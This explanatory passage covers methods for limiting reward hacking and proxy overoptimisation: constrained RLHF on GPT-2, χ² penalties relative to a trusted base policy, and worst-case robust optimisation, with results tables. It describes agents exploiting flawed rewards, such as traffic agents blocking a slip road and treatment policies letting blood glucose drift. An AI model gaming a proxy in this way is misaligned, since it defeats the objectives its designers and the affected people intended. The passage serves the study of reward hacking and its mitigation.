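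A price can also rise smoothly. Weitzman proposed a second scheme in 1978, which Kennedy and colleagues describe as an ordinary tax plus a penalty for missing a quantity target. In the base example, a tax of 6 plus an extra charge of 1.5(x − 4) on the next unit gives a marginal price of 1.5x. If the marginal harm, measured in units of benefit, is also 1.5x, the optimiser chooses the ideal amount whatever its benefit curve. That amount is 4 when the marginal benefit is 10 − x and 8 when it is 20 − x. In the second case, a fixed penalty of 6 would give 14, and a limit of 4 would give 4.

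The rising price works less well when the measure is wrong. If the meter misses the first two units, x is 5.2, compared with 4 under the penalty and 6 under the limit. If the meter reads half the true amount, x is 7.3, compared with 7 and 8. Kennedy and colleagues assume that the regulator can observe emissions, and they argue for a rising price because firms' costs are uncertain. They also note that if several firms face the same rising schedule, large polluters pay more for their last unit than small ones, so the cuts don't all happen where they are cheapest. The trading in Roberts and Spence's scheme solves this problem but makes the scheme harder to administer.

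Combining a penalty with a limit may gain little over a well-chosen simple instrument. In a model of climate policy, *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* found that the best tax produced a global gain of $337 billion and the best permit policy $69 billion. The best combination, permits with an unlimited extra supply at a fixed price, did only slightly better than the tax. But the comparison dealt with uncertain costs and benefits, and a combination may be worth more if the main uncertainty is about harm that the meter fails to record.

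### Stopping where a measure stops working

Another approach restrains the optimisation itself. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) describe an early version for language models in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations, using two scores as rewards. One measured how closely the model's wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of several other measures of the text as a stand-in for true quality.

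Training the model on either score alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. The score at which quality peaks is called a proxy point. The best combination of scores differed from the two separate proxy points, because the scores were correlated and training on one also changed the other. A developer who finds the safe range of each measure separately may therefore get the combination wrong.

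Their most successful method trains the model to reach both proxy points and stay there, while changing as little as possible from the original. It adjusts a weight on each score, and the weight can become negative if the score goes too high. This gave better quality than a fixed combination of the two scores, and quality held up better when training lasted three times as long. Another version, which maximised the combined reward with each proxy point as a ceiling, did worse. The researchers attribute this to unstable training.

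The targets have to be accurate. Setting them 10% too low made quality level off sooner, and setting them 10% too high pushed the scores past the range in which they were useful. Finding the targets took ten training runs. The researchers also tried a search that adjusted the targets during a single run, which saved computation but in one example found only a local optimum.

This design corrects a measure of benefit that becomes misleading at high values. It needs at least occasional access to true quality to find the point where the measure starts to mislead. If the evaluation also misses a harm that is part of the true objective, training can pass the real turning point without anyone noticing.

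### Staying close to a trusted policy

A designer can also keep the optimiser close to behaviour that people already accept. Suppose the trusted choice in the base example is x = 4 and the optimiser may move at most one unit away from it. True harm is then at most 5, however wrong the meter is and however large the benefit becomes. But the optimiser also can't reach a much better choice, even if one exists. Regularised sampling from a filter's accepted set similarly limits how far selection can move from typical responses.

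In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) developed a theory of this approach for agents with a flawed reward. The reward can include a penalty for harm, so the theory also covers an agent that is trained on benefit minus measured harm when its true reward is benefit minus true harm. They object that limits only move the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying constraints and their weights.

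One definition of reward hacking starts with a trusted base policy, such as ordinary human driving. A training reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy does. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw explains that the base policy represents the behaviour a designer had in mind, or the data from which the reward was learned.

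The definition allows the two rewards to differ without limit in situations that the base policy never reaches. Average speed, the flawed reward in the earlier traffic task, is a good guide among human drivers but becomes a poor one when cars learn to block a slip road. Because the correlation does not cover such situations, the theory calls for penalising the agent for entering them.

Let g be the agent's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations of the proxy reward under that policy. The gain in true reward, in its own standard deviations, is then at least

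(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The term χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the agent's behaviour has moved from the base policy's. Each combination of situation and action has a ratio, which is the agent's frequency divided by the base policy's. χ² is the average of these ratios over the agent's own behaviour, minus 1. If the two policies behave identically, χ² is zero.

Suppose r is 0.8 and χ² is 0.25. The subtracted term is then 0.3, so a proxy gain of 0.4 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.125. A proxy gain of 0.2 would not guarantee any true gain. The bound applies only if the agent never does anything that the base policy never does.

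To use the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues train the agent on the proxy reward minus a penalty proportional to the square root of χ². The penalty needs to be larger when the correlation is weaker. This method differs in two ways from the usual practice with language models, which penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' choices of action.

First, χ² is much more sensitive than KL divergence to behaviour that is rare under the base policy. Suppose the base policy takes a certain action 1% of the time and the agent takes it half the time. The square root of χ² is 4.9 and the KL divergence is 1.6. If the base policy takes the action only 0.01% of the time, the square root of χ² rises to 50, but the KL divergence rises only to 3.9.

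The second difference is that the new penalty compares the states the agent reaches as well as the actions it takes in them. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step can stay close to the base policy's actions, but over time the patient's blood glucose moves far outside the healthy range.

The researchers tested the method in five settings. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

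| Setting | Base policy | Proxy with no restraint | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |
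| Watering tomatoes in a gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

For the language model, each response is a single action, so the two ways of comparing behaviour are the same and only the formula differs. The χ² penalty prevented reward hacking in every setting, but the amount of improvement it allowed varied widely. In the glucose task, the agent achieved 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward produced. In the pandemic task it achieved only 11%, so staying close to the base policy ruled out most of the possible improvement.

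These figures also show each penalty at its best, because the researchers chose its weight using the true reward. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the weight this way. In their tests, the χ² penalty worked over a wider range of weights than the usual penalty, so a poorly chosen weight would hurt performance less.

### A worst case over possible rewards

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, tested this method further and found two weaknesses. The first is that its guarantee is loose. For any given policy, they calculate the lowest true reward that is consistent with the correlation, and train the agent to make that worst case as good as possible. The worst-case gain is

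r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the earlier example, this gives 0.14 instead of 0.125. Both formulas become positive at the same proxy gain, 0.3 in that example, so the new one doesn't guarantee improvement for any additional policies. But it gives the exact worst case, which makes it a better basis for choosing between policies.

The second weakness is that the trained agents still did things that the base policy never did. The penalty should have prevented this, but a computer can't calculate χ² directly in a complex task, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate it with a neural network that learns to tell the agent's behaviour from the base policy's. According to Liu and colleagues, that network was trained too little and underestimated how unusual some behaviour was. More thorough training greatly reduced the unfamiliar behaviour. An optimiser can therefore also exploit a measure of distance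 from a trusted policy when the estimate is too low.

Across the settings Liu and colleagues report, the new method had better worst-case results than the original and similar true rewards. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, they also scored each policy on 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The new method usually had a higher average reward, and its results varied less.

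The worst-case figures leave out any run in which the agent did something the base policy never did, because the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad. The researchers report separately how often this happened. They detected no cases in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that the network may have missed rare events.

A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. This assumption rules out implausible worst cases and shows which features an optimiser could exploit. The variant's advantage shrank when the true reward depended on features absent in training, as it does when a designer's measure leaves out a harm.

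Both methods need a value for r, and nobody has a principled way to find it without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The values they kept ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose. A designer could estimate r by having people judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour. Too high an estimate would make the penalty too small, and the agent would move further from the base policy than the evidence justifies.
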